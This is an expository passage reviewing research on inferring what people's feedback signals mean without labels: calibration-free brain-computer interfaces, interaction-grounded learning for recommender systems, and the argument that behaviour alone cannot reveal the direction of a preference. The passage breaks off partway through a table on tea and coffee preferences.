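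In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback is more useful than earlier studies suggested, and that the usual tests don't show its value. They planted errors in good replies and had two models fix them, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. On real conversations, it raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller.

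The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, where a language model judged whether each new reply dealt with the complaint. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison also favours replies written with the complaint in view, since it tests whether they addressed it.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the reply written with feedback had solved the problem, and had a language model judge which of the two replies was better. For the larger model's replies to real users, the judge chose the successful reply only 34% of the time. If that figure is roughly right, a company that uses such a judge to filter feedback may discard corrections that users needed.

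Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of feedback that should apply to anyone who asked the same question. They left out, for example, a reply from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. A chatbot should remember that about the person, even though it is useless for improving everyone's pasta recipes.

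## A brain-computer interface that is not told which signal means yes

The systems described so far that learned what a person's signals meant all started from something known, such as labelled keys, cash payments or a therapist's judgements. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, tried to do without this. Their program moves a cursor around a grid while a user with a goal in mind silently judges each move correct or incorrect. The program receives a measurement of the user's brain activity after each move, but it starts with no information about the goal or which kind of activity means "correct".

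Electrodes on the scalp record a slightly different pattern of voltage when people see a device make a mistake than when they see it make a correct move. Researchers call these patterns error-related potentials. They vary from person to person, so a brain-computer interface, which lets someone control a device through brain activity, normally needs a calibration session first. The user spends 30 to 40 minutes judging moves towards a goal that the researchers chose. A classifier trained on those examples can tell "correct" from "incorrect" about 80% of the time.

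*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes a chicken-and-egg problem for a machine without calibration. It needs to understand the signals to find out what the user wants, but it can't collect examples of what the signals mean without already knowing what the user wants. A robot that sees a visitor staring has the same problem.

### Testing every goal for consistency

The method relies on users pursuing one goal at a time and giving the same kind of signal for the same judgement. It has four steps.

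1. The designer lists every possible goal. On a grid of five by five squares, there are 25.
2. For each goal, the program works out which of the cursor's past moves would have been correct, and labels the signals to match. This produces 25 copies of the same signals with different labels.
3. The program trains a separate classifier on each copy. Each one learns what "correct" and "incorrect" signals would look like if that goal were the true one.
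4. It checks how well each classifier predicts signals it has not seen, and favours the goal whose classifier does best.

Labelling the signals according to the true goal separates them into two distinct groups, while labelling them according to a false goal mixes them up. Once the program has found the goal, it can also interpret the signals, because the goal determines their labels.

To score a goal, the program removes one signal, trains the classifier on the rest, and calculates how probable the missing signal was, given the label that the goal implies. It repeats this for every signal and multiplies the results:

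score of a goal = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The program accepts a goal when its score is at least nine times that of every other goal. It then treats the labels for that goal as known, so it finds later goals faster.

The same approach works with other signals. In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou describes an earlier robot that arranged cubes and took spoken feedback. A user could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, as long as they used the words consistently.

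### Two goals in a T-shaped world

Grizou and colleagues use a world of seven squares arranged in a T to explain the main difficulty. The cursor can move left and right along the top, or up and down the stem. The goal is at either the left end of the top (G1) or the right end (G2). The user wants G1, but the program is given only the two possible goals.

Suppose the user's brain produces signal A after a correct move and signal B after an incorrect one. The program can tell A from B but has no information about which one means the move was correct.

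| Move | Signal | Meaning if the goal is G1 | Meaning if the goal is G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the top | A | correct | incorrect |
| Right along the top | B | incorrect | correct |
| Up the trunk | A | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | B | incorrect | incorrect |

If the cursor moves only along the top, both goals fit the signals perfectly. Under G1, A always means "correct", and under G2 it always means "incorrect". The program therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants G1 and whose brain produces A for correct moves from someone who wants G2 and whose brain produces A for incorrect moves, and another thousand moves along the top would not help.

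Moves in the trunk show what the signals mean, because the cursor has to go up the trunk to reach either end. The user produces signal A when the cursor goes up, so A means "correct" whichever end is the goal. But if the cursor stayed in the trunk, the program could never identify which end the user wanted.

The two kinds of move together identify the goal. If the goal were G2, signal A would mean "incorrect" after a move to the left and "correct" after a move up the trunk. A consistent user would not use one signal for both meanings, so the goal must be G1.

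The program also needs enough moves of both kinds. Suppose the cursor makes eight moves along the top and two in the trunk, half in each direction. Under G2, four of the five A signals have the label "incorrect", so a classifier that reads A as "incorrect" is still right 80% of the time. Under G1, the opposite reading is right every time. If noise flips one signal in five, accuracy falls to 68% under G2 and 80% under G1, and ten moves are too few to show that difference reliably.

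### Choosing moves that settle both questions

Grizou and colleagues have the program look for moves after which the expected signal depends on the goal. If it headed for whichever goal looked most likely, it might make the same uninformative moves over and over.

In the T-shaped world, suppose the cursor has moved only along the top. Another move to the left should produce signal A whether the goal is G1 or G2, so it would not help to decide between them. A move down the trunk would help, because it is incorrect under both goals but the signal for "incorrect" should be B if the goal is G1 and A if it is G2.

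If the cursor has moved only in the trunk, both goals imply that A means "correct", but a move to the left is correct only under G1. The signal after that move should be A if the goal is G1 and B if it is G2, so the cursor should try the top.

On the full grid, the program takes 20 signals it has already received and calculates how probable each would be after every possible move, under each of the 25 goals. It rates a move as more informative the more these probabilities differ between goals, giving likelier goals more weight. It plans a route through the most informative moves until one goal passes the threshold, then goes straight to that goal.

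Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, compared several strategies for choosing moves, using recorded brain signals from ten people. Always heading for the most likely goal never identified any goal within 400 moves. Choosing moves only to separate the goals, without considering what the signals might mean, also did poorly. The fastest strategy was to choose moves by considering both the goals and the possible meanings of the signals. Random moves worked fairly well on an open grid, where they soon provide a mix of evidence, but the researchers expect them to do worse in a maze.

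### Results with synthetic and recorded signals

The first tests used artificial signals, with 100 simulated runs for each condition. The results depended most on how accurately a classifier could separate the two kinds of signal if it had the right labels. When that accuracy was above 90%, the program found over 30 goals on average in 500 moves, but at 50–60% it failed to settle on even one.

This kind of failure is useful because the program kept searching instead of guessing. It chose a wrong first goal only nine times across all the simulations with artificial signals.

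The researchers then used brain signals recorded in an earlier experiment. With the clearest signals, the program found about 20 goals in 500 moves, and its first goal was always right. Classifiers calibrated on 200, 300 or 400 examples got the first goal right in only 23% to 76% of runs, depending on signal quality and the length of calibration. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the calibrated classifiers stopped learning after calibration.

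Recorded signals also can't show how people react to a machine that is still learning what their signals mean. Users may change their behaviour if they think it has misunderstood them.

### Tests with live users

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* reports a live test in which four people each completed five runs, with a different goal each time. The program found the right goal in all 20 runs, after an average of 85 cursor moves (range 47 to 157), made one every three seconds. Calibration for this kind of interface usually takes 300 to 600 examples. The result is impressive, but a system that failed one run in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a mistake.

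Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues ran a longer test in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015). Eight people each judged 500 moves over about 50 minutes, and the target changed whenever the cursor reached it. The researchers also used the recordings to simulate what would have happened if the system had calibrated first.

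| Average per user over 500 moves | Without calibration (live) | With calibration (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves before reaching the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.5 | 0.1 |

People got more done without calibration, but about 18% of the targets the cursor reached were wrong, compared with 2–3% in the simulation. That error rate may be acceptable in a game, but not for controlling a wheelchair. Results also varied widely between users. One reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two of each.

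The program treats each target it reaches as the true one and labels the past signals accordingly, so a mistake can affect what it learns next. These mistakes had a limited effect because neighbouring targets imply nearly the same feedback. More than 90% of the labels were correct for every user, but the remaining errors noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy for some users. Iturrate and colleagues also suspect that users were confused when the cursor moved to gather information instead of approaching the target.

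The live systems had an extra action that the T-shaped world doesn't include. In a straight corridor with a possible goal at each end, every move towards one goal is a move away from the other, so moves alone can't settle what the signals mean. Grizou and colleagues therefore let the cursor announce that it had arrived, which is correct only at the goal. Announcing this in the middle of the corridor is wrong under either goal, so the response to it helps show what the signals mean, as the response to a move in the trunk of the T does.

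Iturrate and colleagues also used the fact that brain signals are, on average, stronger after errors than after correct moves. Their program gave extra weight to goals under which the "incorrect" signals were stronger. This anchor gave the program a hint about which signal meant "no".

The hint was modest. Suppose the signals after errors are 1.2 times as strong (an invented figure). The program multiplies the score of the correct reading by 1.2 and divides the score of its mirror image by 1.2, which favours the correct reading by 1.44 to 1. That is enough to break a tie but not to outweigh much evidence from the moves. For a user whose brain responded more strongly to correct moves, the hint would favour the wrong reading.

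### Applying the method to gaze and clicks

In principle, this method would suit subject 3, who stared at Robovie II when it moved too fast. It doesn't assume that a stare means approval, so it can handle an inverted signal as easily as an ordinary one. But its requirements are much easier to meet on a grid than in a museum or a news feed.

The designer needs a list of possible goals that includes the true one. Robovie II had six adjustable settings, and allowing just three values for each would give 729 combinations. A computer can score that many, but neighbouring combinations would be hard to tell apart in half an hour. The list may also leave out what the person wants, such as for the robot to go away. The program could then choose a wrong goal with high confidence, because it compares the listed goals only with each other.

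The user also has to signal consistently. Iturrate and colleagues warn that switching targets partway through could greatly slow the program and spoil its labels. Gaze is not consistent enough, since its meaning changed with the instructions in the snack experiments. For a Facebook user who hides nearly every post, whether or not they liked it, the method would probably never reach a decision, though that is better than reaching a wrong one.

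The hardest requirement to meet is that the possible goals must agree in some situations. Suppose a feed covers ten topics, and a person may like or dislike each of them. That gives 1,024 possible sets of tastes, and every set has an exact opposite. If clicks fit one set when a click means "like", they fit the opposite set equally well when a click means "dislike". The feed is like the top of the T without the trunk, and a later section explains the general result.

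A designer could include events that nobody wants, such as a page that never loads or a robot that bumps into people, to learn how each person reacts to something they dislike. If a visitor stares after being bumped, perhaps staring goes with dislike in that person. But this works only if a stare means the same thing after a collision as it does when the robot waves its arm too fast. A collision is startling, and most people would probably look at the robot afterwards whatever their usual habits. Error-related potentials suit the method better because the user makes the same kind of judgement after every move.

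Gathering the evidence can also do harm. An uninformative or wrong move on the grid wastes only three seconds, but a robot that tested whether visitors disliked high speeds would have to frighten some of them.

### Other ways to interpret unlabelled signals

Some researchers have worked out which signal means "yes" from how often it should occur. Iturrate and colleagues describe a system by Kindermans and colleagues that lets people spell words by watching letters flash on a screen. Only one flash in six should include the letter the person wants, so the rarer brain response must mean "yes". Using this method with gaze would be risky, because you would need to know in advance how often the person is pleased.

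*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a robot that learned what a teacher's gestures meant while it learned a task. The robot could tell whether an action was right from a reward programmed in advance, or from feedback it could already interpret, and it used this to work out which action each gesture referred to.

*First Contact* (2022) uses no list of goals. It assumes that people's commands are less erratic when an interface is intuitive, just as typing is less erratic on a familiar keyboard than on a scrambled one. The system therefore searches for an interface that gives users a lot of influence over what happens and keeps their commands orderly. This makes sense for commands, because people adapt them to get results, but a person who stares at a robot may not be trying to control it.

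*IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) applies the consistency test to entering a PIN. The screen shows the ten digits, half in yellow and half in grey, and the colours change after every press. Users press a button to indicate the colour of their digit, but the nine buttons are blank, and each user privately decides which ones mean yellow. If someone presses the same button once when the 7 is yellow and again when it is grey, their digit cannot be 7. If two digits always had opposite colours, the program could not tell them apart, as with the two ends of the T, so it has to give them the same colour some of the time.

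The method worked for the 24 participants, but they took 38 seconds on average to enter four digits, compared with 24 seconds when the buttons had colours and 1.4 seconds on an ordinary keypad. Many began by using all nine buttons, and three weeks later most used only two or three. These results suggest that many people don't want to choose their own signals, a question raised in the 2014 paper. McConkey and colleagues say it is still unclear how such interfaces could be useful in everyday life. People with inverted signals might benefit more, since they have not chosen to signal differently and may not realise that they do.

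Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, replaced the short list of goals with a continuous range. Twenty-nine people each kept a face in mind while watching a rapid series of other faces. For any possible target face, the program calculates how much each face on the screen differed from it, then tests whether the brain signals predict those differences better than shuffled signals do. Among 60 candidates, it ranked the true face about seventh on average, compared with about thirtieth for guessing.

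That experiment still needed a fixed formula for how similar two faces are. The researchers also pooled 9,234 brain responses from all the participants and adjusted the images mathematically, as though everyone had been thinking of the same face. The result shows that the approach can work for a group with broadly similar responses, but not that it can identify one person whose responses are reversed. The researchers have not yet tested the approach in real time.

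Developers of implanted interfaces use a related idea to keep a working system accurate. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* explains that the system can guess afterwards where the user was trying to move the cursor, then retrain itself on those guesses. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, a method of this kind worked with one user over a month. These systems start with a decoder that already works reasonably well, so they have to track gradual changes in the signals rather than learn what the signals mean from scratch.

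A newer approach avoids calibrating for each person by using a foundation model, a large network trained in advance on other data. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) tests this on brain responses to flickering targets. On one data set, accuracy averaged 71.8% with one-second trials when the researchers left out one subject. On another data set, a small amount of calibration data from the user improved performance significantly. A model that relies on what it learned elsewhere is likely to do worst for someone whose signals are unusual.

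Research on reward learning has also begun to treat the meaning of feedback as something to learn. *MAVRL* (2026) uses several types of feedback at once to estimate what people want, and fits a separate model of how each type relates to the reward. This could correct a designer's mistake about a whole type of feedback, but not about one person who uses it in the opposite way to everyone else.

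## A recommender system that infers how each user signals

The brain-computer interface that worked without calibration tested a short list of possible goals, and one person judged every move. A service that recommends news or photographs has millions of users, cannot list all their possible tastes, and gets no reaction to most of what it shows. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities have developed interaction-grounded learning for this situation. The personalised form of the method estimates how each user's clicks, likes and lack of response relate to what that user wants.

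### Learning from feedback of unknown meaning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) defined the problem. In each round, the system observes a context, such as who the user is, and takes an action, such as recommending an article. It then receives feedback, which could be a click, a gesture or a recording of brain activity. The feedback depends on a reward the system can't observe, and the system starts with no information about how the two are related. One of the paper's examples is a smart speaker that learns how its owner shows pleasure or annoyance.

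The system has to learn a policy and, at the same time, a decoder that converts feedback into an estimated reward. It can't simply raise the decoded reward, because a decoder that counts all feedback as good gives every policy a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore compare each policy with choosing at random:

score = (policy's success rate − random success rate) × decoder quality

Decoder quality is 1 if the decoder is always right, 0 if its output is unrelated to the reward, and −1 if it always gives the opposite of the right answer. The system can calculate the score from its data, but it can't observe the success rates or the decoder quality separately. This is a problem because the worst possible policy with a reversed decoder also gets a positive score, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

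The researchers rule out the reversed pair by assuming that random actions mostly fail. With ten options and one right answer, random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The best policy with a correct decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and the worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the system picks the correct pair. With only two options, random choice succeeds half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so the system can't tell them apart. The rarity of success distinguishes the correct interpretation from the reversed one, as the labelled keys did for the cartoon dog.

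In a test with 60,000 handwritten digits, the system guessed each digit and received a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It wasn't told which picture meant "right", but it learned to read 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a system that was told directly whether each guess was right.

### What the feedback may depend on

The problem cannot be solved without an assumption that links feedback to reward. Three papers make different assumptions about what besides satisfaction can affect a person's feedback.

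| Paper | What else can affect the feedback | Meaning for a recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | nothing | everyone shows satisfaction in the same way, for every item |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | the item | the signs of satisfaction vary between items, but not between users |
| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | the user | each user has a personal signal convention and uses it for every item |

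In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) needed the second assumption for brain signals, which also reflect what the person is looking at. In their simulated task, a person imagines the number 7, 8 or 9 and a computer displays its guess. The brain's response reflects both the number displayed and the person's judgement of whether it matches. The 2021 method guessed about 33% of the numbers correctly, no better than chance. The 2022 method guessed 89% correctly when the signal had little noise, and 64% when it had more.

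Only the third assumption allows two people to use the same signal in opposite ways. It comes from *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022). *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), an AIhub article by two of the same researchers, illustrates it with a dog that wags its tail happily at dinner and a cat that wags its tail in anger at being served kibble.

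To show why this flexibility matters in practice, the researchers cite a study in which older users of a recommender system clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. Under a fixed reward for clicks, the older users would appear far more satisfied.

### Guessing the item from the reaction

The two earlier methods compare feedback across users, which doesn't work if each user signals differently. Maghakian and colleagues instead have the system predict which item it recommended, given the user and their reaction. They call this inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working out a movement from its result.

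The prediction is useful under the assumption that a reaction depends only on who the user is and how they felt, because the reaction can then give a clue to the item only through that feeling. If someone accidentally taps "save" on one in a hundred articles, whatever the article, the taps are rare but give no clue to which article was on the screen, so the system learns nothing from them. AIhub describes the method more simply as a search for rare signals, but a signal must also depend on the item.

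The next step is to work out how strong a clue an indifferent reaction could give. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the system had recommended a particular item, once it has observed such a reaction:

chance after = chance before × (chance that this item leaves the user indifferent) ÷ (chance that a random item does)

The chance that this item leaves the user indifferent can't be more than 1. The method assumes that a random item has a more than one-half chance of doing so, because most people don't care about most of what they see. The first chance divided by the second is therefore less than 2. This means an indifferent reaction can't make any item more than twice as likely as it was before, so if a reaction does, the user was not indifferent.

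This reasoning also requires that a given user's reactions of each kind always come from the same state of mind. Someone who sometimes skips things they like and sometimes things that bore them would not meet this condition.

Suppose a service shows a user one of ten articles at random, so each has a 10% chance. The user would save the one article they like, share the one they dislike to mock it, and ignore the other eight, which they don't care about.

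| Reaction | Articles that could have caused it | Chance of each afterwards | Compared with before | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | 8 | 12.5% | 1.25 times | indifferent |
| Saves | 1 | 100% | 10 times | not indifferent |
| Shares | 1 | 100% | 10 times | not indifferent |

The numbers would be the same for someone who shares what they like and saves what they dislike. The calculation shows that the user felt strongly but not whether they were pleased.

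To find the direction, the method needs a "definitely negative" signal, which satisfied users never send and dissatisfied users send at least some of the time. A dislike button is the obvious choice. The designer estimates α (alpha), the share of dissatisfied reactions that include this signal, and the system then scores each reaction:

- 0 if it makes the item no more than twice as likely as before
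- −1/α if it makes the item more than twice as likely and is the definitely negative signal
- +1 if it makes the item more than twice as likely and is anything else

Suppose the user presses "dislike" 20% of the time that the disliked article appears and shares it the other 80%. With α set to 0.2, a press scores −5 and a share scores +1, so the article averages 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The liked article averages +1, and the other eight average 0. The system therefore learns to show the liked article and avoid the disliked one, although it scored most of the mocking shares as positive. For a user who shares what they like, the same rule treats shares the opposite way.

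The result depends on how often each person uses the dislike button. If the user in the example pressed it only 10% of the time, the disliked article would average +0.4, and the system would rank it above the eight that the user doesn't care about. If they never pressed it, the article would average +1, the same as the one they like. A designer can guard against this by lowering α, which gives each press more weight, but accidental presses then distort the averages more. With α at 0.05, a press scores −20, so a user who pressed the button by mistake one time in twenty would lower a liked article's average to −0.05.

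The method lets the meaning of most signals vary between people but uses one value of α for everybody. For someone who never complains, the system has to generalise from similar users who do.

### Why two states were not enough

The first version of the personalised method had only two states, satisfied and not satisfied. It treated every strong reaction as satisfaction, so in the example it would be as likely to show the mocked article as the liked one.

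Maghakian and colleagues noticed in data from a working product that the two-state version sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback. Since people ignore most content, a dislike can be as hard to provoke as a like, and both depend on the item. AIhub gives the example of a dog that is terrified of a lawnmower but rarely hears one, so it rarely shakes with fear. The two-state version would treat the shaking as a sign of delight and act to cause more of it.

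*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), reproduced the problem with simulated users who could like, dislike, click, skip or do nothing. Dissatisfied users skipped 80% of the time and pressed "dislike" the other 20%. The two-state version alternated between maximising satisfaction and maximising dissatisfaction. The three-state version never optimised for dissatisfaction, and it learned from the occasional dislikes that a skip was also negative.

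When the researchers made dislikes rarer, the three-state version took longer to learn but then performed well. They changed the rate for all users at once, so they did not test what happens to a few people who never press the dislike button.

### Simulated users who reverse their words

The most direct test of inverted signals used a standard dataset of forest types. The system predicted which type of forest grew on a piece of land from a description of the land. One of 100 simulated users then responded with one of 100 words. Half of the users said a "good" word when the prediction was right and a "bad" word when it was wrong, and the other half did the reverse. The idea for the reversal came from words that change meaning over time, such as "terrific", which once meant "inspiring terror".

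The system received the user's identity and the word, but no information about which words were good or which users' signals were reversed. It separated the users into two groups and the words into two groups. A single decoder for everyone could not have done this, because the opposite signals from the two halves of the users would have cancelled out.

The task suited the method. Every user was perfectly consistent, and each guess was either right or wrong, so the system did not have to tell dislike from indifference. It could also recognise returning users, which a museum robot often can't do.

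### Simulated readers of Facebook news

The second test used public posts from May to November 2016 on the Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The researchers treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. They compared the three-state method with two systems based on weightings that Facebook had used, one that maximised emoji reactions other than likes and one that maximised comments.

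The system rewarded for emoji maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who in the simulation used many of the emoji to express dissatisfaction. The system rewarded for comments worked for CBS readers but made ABC, Fox and *New York Times* readers more dissatisfied. Only the three-state method consistently showed all five groups posts they enjoyed.

These results show that a single reward can suit one group and work against another, but they are weak evidence about real readers. Facebook's records contained reactions but no satisfaction ratings, so the researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative for each group, partly from the reactions it had received. They then simulated readers whose reactions followed from those classifications. The method treated the angry reaction as definitely negative, which was bound to work in the simulation if the researchers had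 classified posts with many angry reactions as negative.

The two competitors were also simpler than Facebook's real formula, which combined many signals. In the simulation, everyone who read the same outlet had the same convention, so no CNN reader, for example, reacted differently from other CNN readers.

### Production data from Windows

The third test used millions of interactions with a service that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies it as Windows Spotlight. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. According to AIhub, engineers had refined the existing system's reward function by trial and error over many years.

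The table compares both versions of the new method with this hand-made reward. A value of 1 means no difference, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version was clearly worse, with about 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes. The three-state version matched the hand-made reward within the margin of error, since all three of its ranges include 1.

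The researchers call this performance "comparable" in the workshop paper and "equivalent" in the caption in the later paper, but in that paper's discussion they say the method outperforms the hand-made reward. In their conference slides (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023, under the same title as the paper), they claim a tie on positive signals and an improvement on negative ones. AIhub also reports fewer negative signals, although the best estimate in the table is 7% more dislikes.

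A second comparison, on data from other dates, might support the stronger claim. The three-state version had a value of 0.918 for dislikes, about 30% lower than the 1.311 for a system that maximised clicks. The caption names the click-maximising system as the baseline, but a baseline should have a value of exactly 1. If the true baseline was the hand-made reward, which the paper does not state, the three-state version received about 8% fewer dislikes than that reward.

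Even a tie with the hand-made reward is useful, because the method didn't require anyone to choose weights for clicks and likes and, according to the workshop paper, used about a tenth as much historical data.

But the test is of little use for judging how well the system serves people with inverted signals, because it counts more clicks, more likes and fewer dislikes as success. If a few people clicked on pictures that annoyed them, a system that served them better would get fewer clicks and score worse. The workshop paper acknowledges that the method is hard to evaluate without knowing the true reward, and suggests using later outcomes, such as whether people renew a subscription.

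The paper also says that each user in its tests gave feedback in only one interaction. If that is true of the Windows data, the system could learn how users with similar features tended to signal, but it could not learn any one person's habits.

### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that strong feelings are rare when items appear at random. Suppose a user likes six of the ten articles and doesn't care about the other four. If the user saves an article, the chance that it is any particular one of the six rises from 10% to about 17%, and the system treats the save as a sign of indifference. If the user ignores an article, the chance that it is any particular one of the other four rises from 10% to 25%, and the system treats ignoring it as a sign of satisfaction. An enthusiastic reader of a well-chosen selection would therefore get the articles they care about least.

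Real services don't choose items at random, and a good one shows many things that people like. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to items the service seldom shows, which approximates a random selection. The correction doesn't help if people would also have strong feelings about most randomly chosen items.

The method also assumes that each person uses the same convention for every item, and often they don't. Someone may press "haha" at a joke they enjoy and at a politician they despise. A football fan may comment on every match report, good or bad, because they have something to say about football. A comment from this fan then makes it more than twice as likely that the item shown was a match report, so the system infers strong feelings and, if there is no dislike, counts the comment as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues accept that reactions can depend on content in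 practice, but say that the problem is intractable if reactions may depend on both the user and the item in any way.

The same difficulty would arise with robots. Subject 3 stared at Robovie II when it moved too fast, but her gaze may have had its usual meaning when the robot changed its distance from her. The method would try to fit one convention to both situations.

The definitely negative signal causes the most serious problem, because the method cannot correct a mistake about its meaning. A reader who presses "angry" on an article about a factory's pollution, but is glad to have read it, breaks the rule that satisfied users never send this signal. The system would then avoid recommending the kind of article the reader values.

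Facebook's hide button would be just as risky. Suppose a service used hides as the definitely negative signal, with α at 0.2, and someone hid only the few posts they had enjoyed, to mark them as read. Each of those posts would score −5, so the system would avoid them more strongly than anything else in the feed. Someone who hid nearly every post would be safer, because their hides would contain no information about what they liked and would score 0.

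A designer could choose a different definitely negative signal for each user, or use a definitely positive one, which the method also permits. Either choice would require knowing in advance what at least one of each user's signals means.

### An algorithm with a proven guarantee

The personalised method had worked in tests, but nobody had proved that it would find a good policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) identified a weakness in it and gave the first such proof in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*.

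The weakness is the sharp cut-off at twice the original chance. The system has to estimate these chances from limited data, and a tiny error can change the reward from 0, at an estimate of 1.99 times, to 1, at 2.01 times. Zhang and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a ramp, on which the reward rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the estimated chances are accurate, the ramp never overstates the reward for any item and is exactly right for the user's best one, so the policy that scores highest on the ramp is the best policy.

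They proved that regret, the total satisfaction lost compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than roughly the number of interactions to the power of two-thirds. With a thousand times as many interactions, the bound on total regret rises a hundredfold, so the bound on the average loss per interaction falls to a tenth. This average covers all users, so a small average loss could still fall entirely on a few of them.

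The proof keeps the assumption that each user has one convention for every item. It also requires the following:

- There are only two states, so the guarantee doesn't cover telling dislike from indifference.
- The models available to the system include one that describes the users correctly.
- Each user likes fewer than half of the items on average, and likes at least one of them often enough. If a user likes an average of two items in ten, for example, the best item must please them more than a quarter of the time.

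One test used handwritten digits again, but the meaning of the feedback now depended on the context. After a correct guess, the system received a picture of the next digit up, and after a wrong guess, the next digit down. A picture of a 5 meant "right" if the original digit was a 4 and "wrong" if it was a 6. The better of the two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the cut-off. This difference is smaller than the variation between the four runs, though the researchers describe the ramp's advantage as clear.

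In the other test, the system answered 20,000 questions, choosing each time from one good answer and four bad ones. It received a written comment on each choice, and learned from the comments to choose good answers more often. But a language model wrote the comments, following instructions to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, so the simulated users had no unusual ways of expressing themselves.

### Conversations with several steps

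In all of this work, the person reacts to a single action. But a chatbot may ask several questions before it books a table, and the customer may react only to the booking. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to such sequences.

Their algorithm first learns how to reach each final situation and sets aside those it can rarely reach. In the rest, it tries final actions at random and learns to predict the action from the person's feedback, as before. It then uses the estimated rewards to improve the whole sequence of actions. The researchers proved that regret grows no faster than roughly the number of conversations to the power of three-quarters. Cutting the bound on average loss to a tenth therefore takes ten thousand times as many conversations, whereas before it took a thousand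 times as many interactions.

The extension also needs new assumptions. The feedback must depend on the person, the final situation and whether the outcome satisfied them, but not on how the system got there. A customer who is happy with the table but complains about the number of questions would break this assumption.

Some final situations are also equally good or bad whatever the system does, for example when a chatbot can only reply "I don't know". The feedback then contains no information about which action the system took, so the designer has to specify how good or bad that situation is.

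In one simulated test, the system took three steps per episode, choosing from five actions at each step. Feedback was 1 for success and 0 for failure in 70% of episodes, and the reverse in the other 30%. The algorithm reached an average reward of about 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.729. A system that treated 1 as success in every episode would have averaged about 0.51 at best, with 0.729 in the majority of episodes and almost nothing in the rest. But the algorithm had access to a label for each type of episode, and a real system would have no such label for people whose signals are inverted.

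The other test used about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings. The system chose a question to ask and then a booking, and its average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1. The researchers could not use the full algorithm because every conversation is different and the system can't learn a separate route to each. They collected the first 500 examples with random choices instead, so their guarantee does not cover this result. A language model again wrote the customers' comments, instructed to express satisfaction with correct bookings and dissatisfaction with wrong ones.

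## Why behaviour alone cannot show which way a preference points

Every system described so far that learned what a person's signals meant relied on an assumption it could not learn from the signals, such as the rule that satisfied users never press "dislike". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what a person does and infers a reward function that would explain it.

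### A planner and its negative

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value of each option to that person. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes the person's skills, false beliefs and bad habits. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R), which is all that an observer can record.

Every planner has a negative, written −p, which does what p would do if all the rewards had the opposite sign. Three lines show what happens when the negative planner pursues the opposite reward:

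1. −p(X) = p(−X) for any reward function X, by definition.
2. −p(−R) = p(−(−R)), putting −R in place of X.
3. −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

A planner pursuing a reward therefore behaves exactly like its negative pursuing the opposite reward.

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. Each row of the table explains all her choices.

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | Her choice | What a machine should bring her |
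|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | takes the drink she values more | tea | tea |
| −1 | +1 | takes the drink she values less | tea | coffee |
| 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever she values | tea | either |

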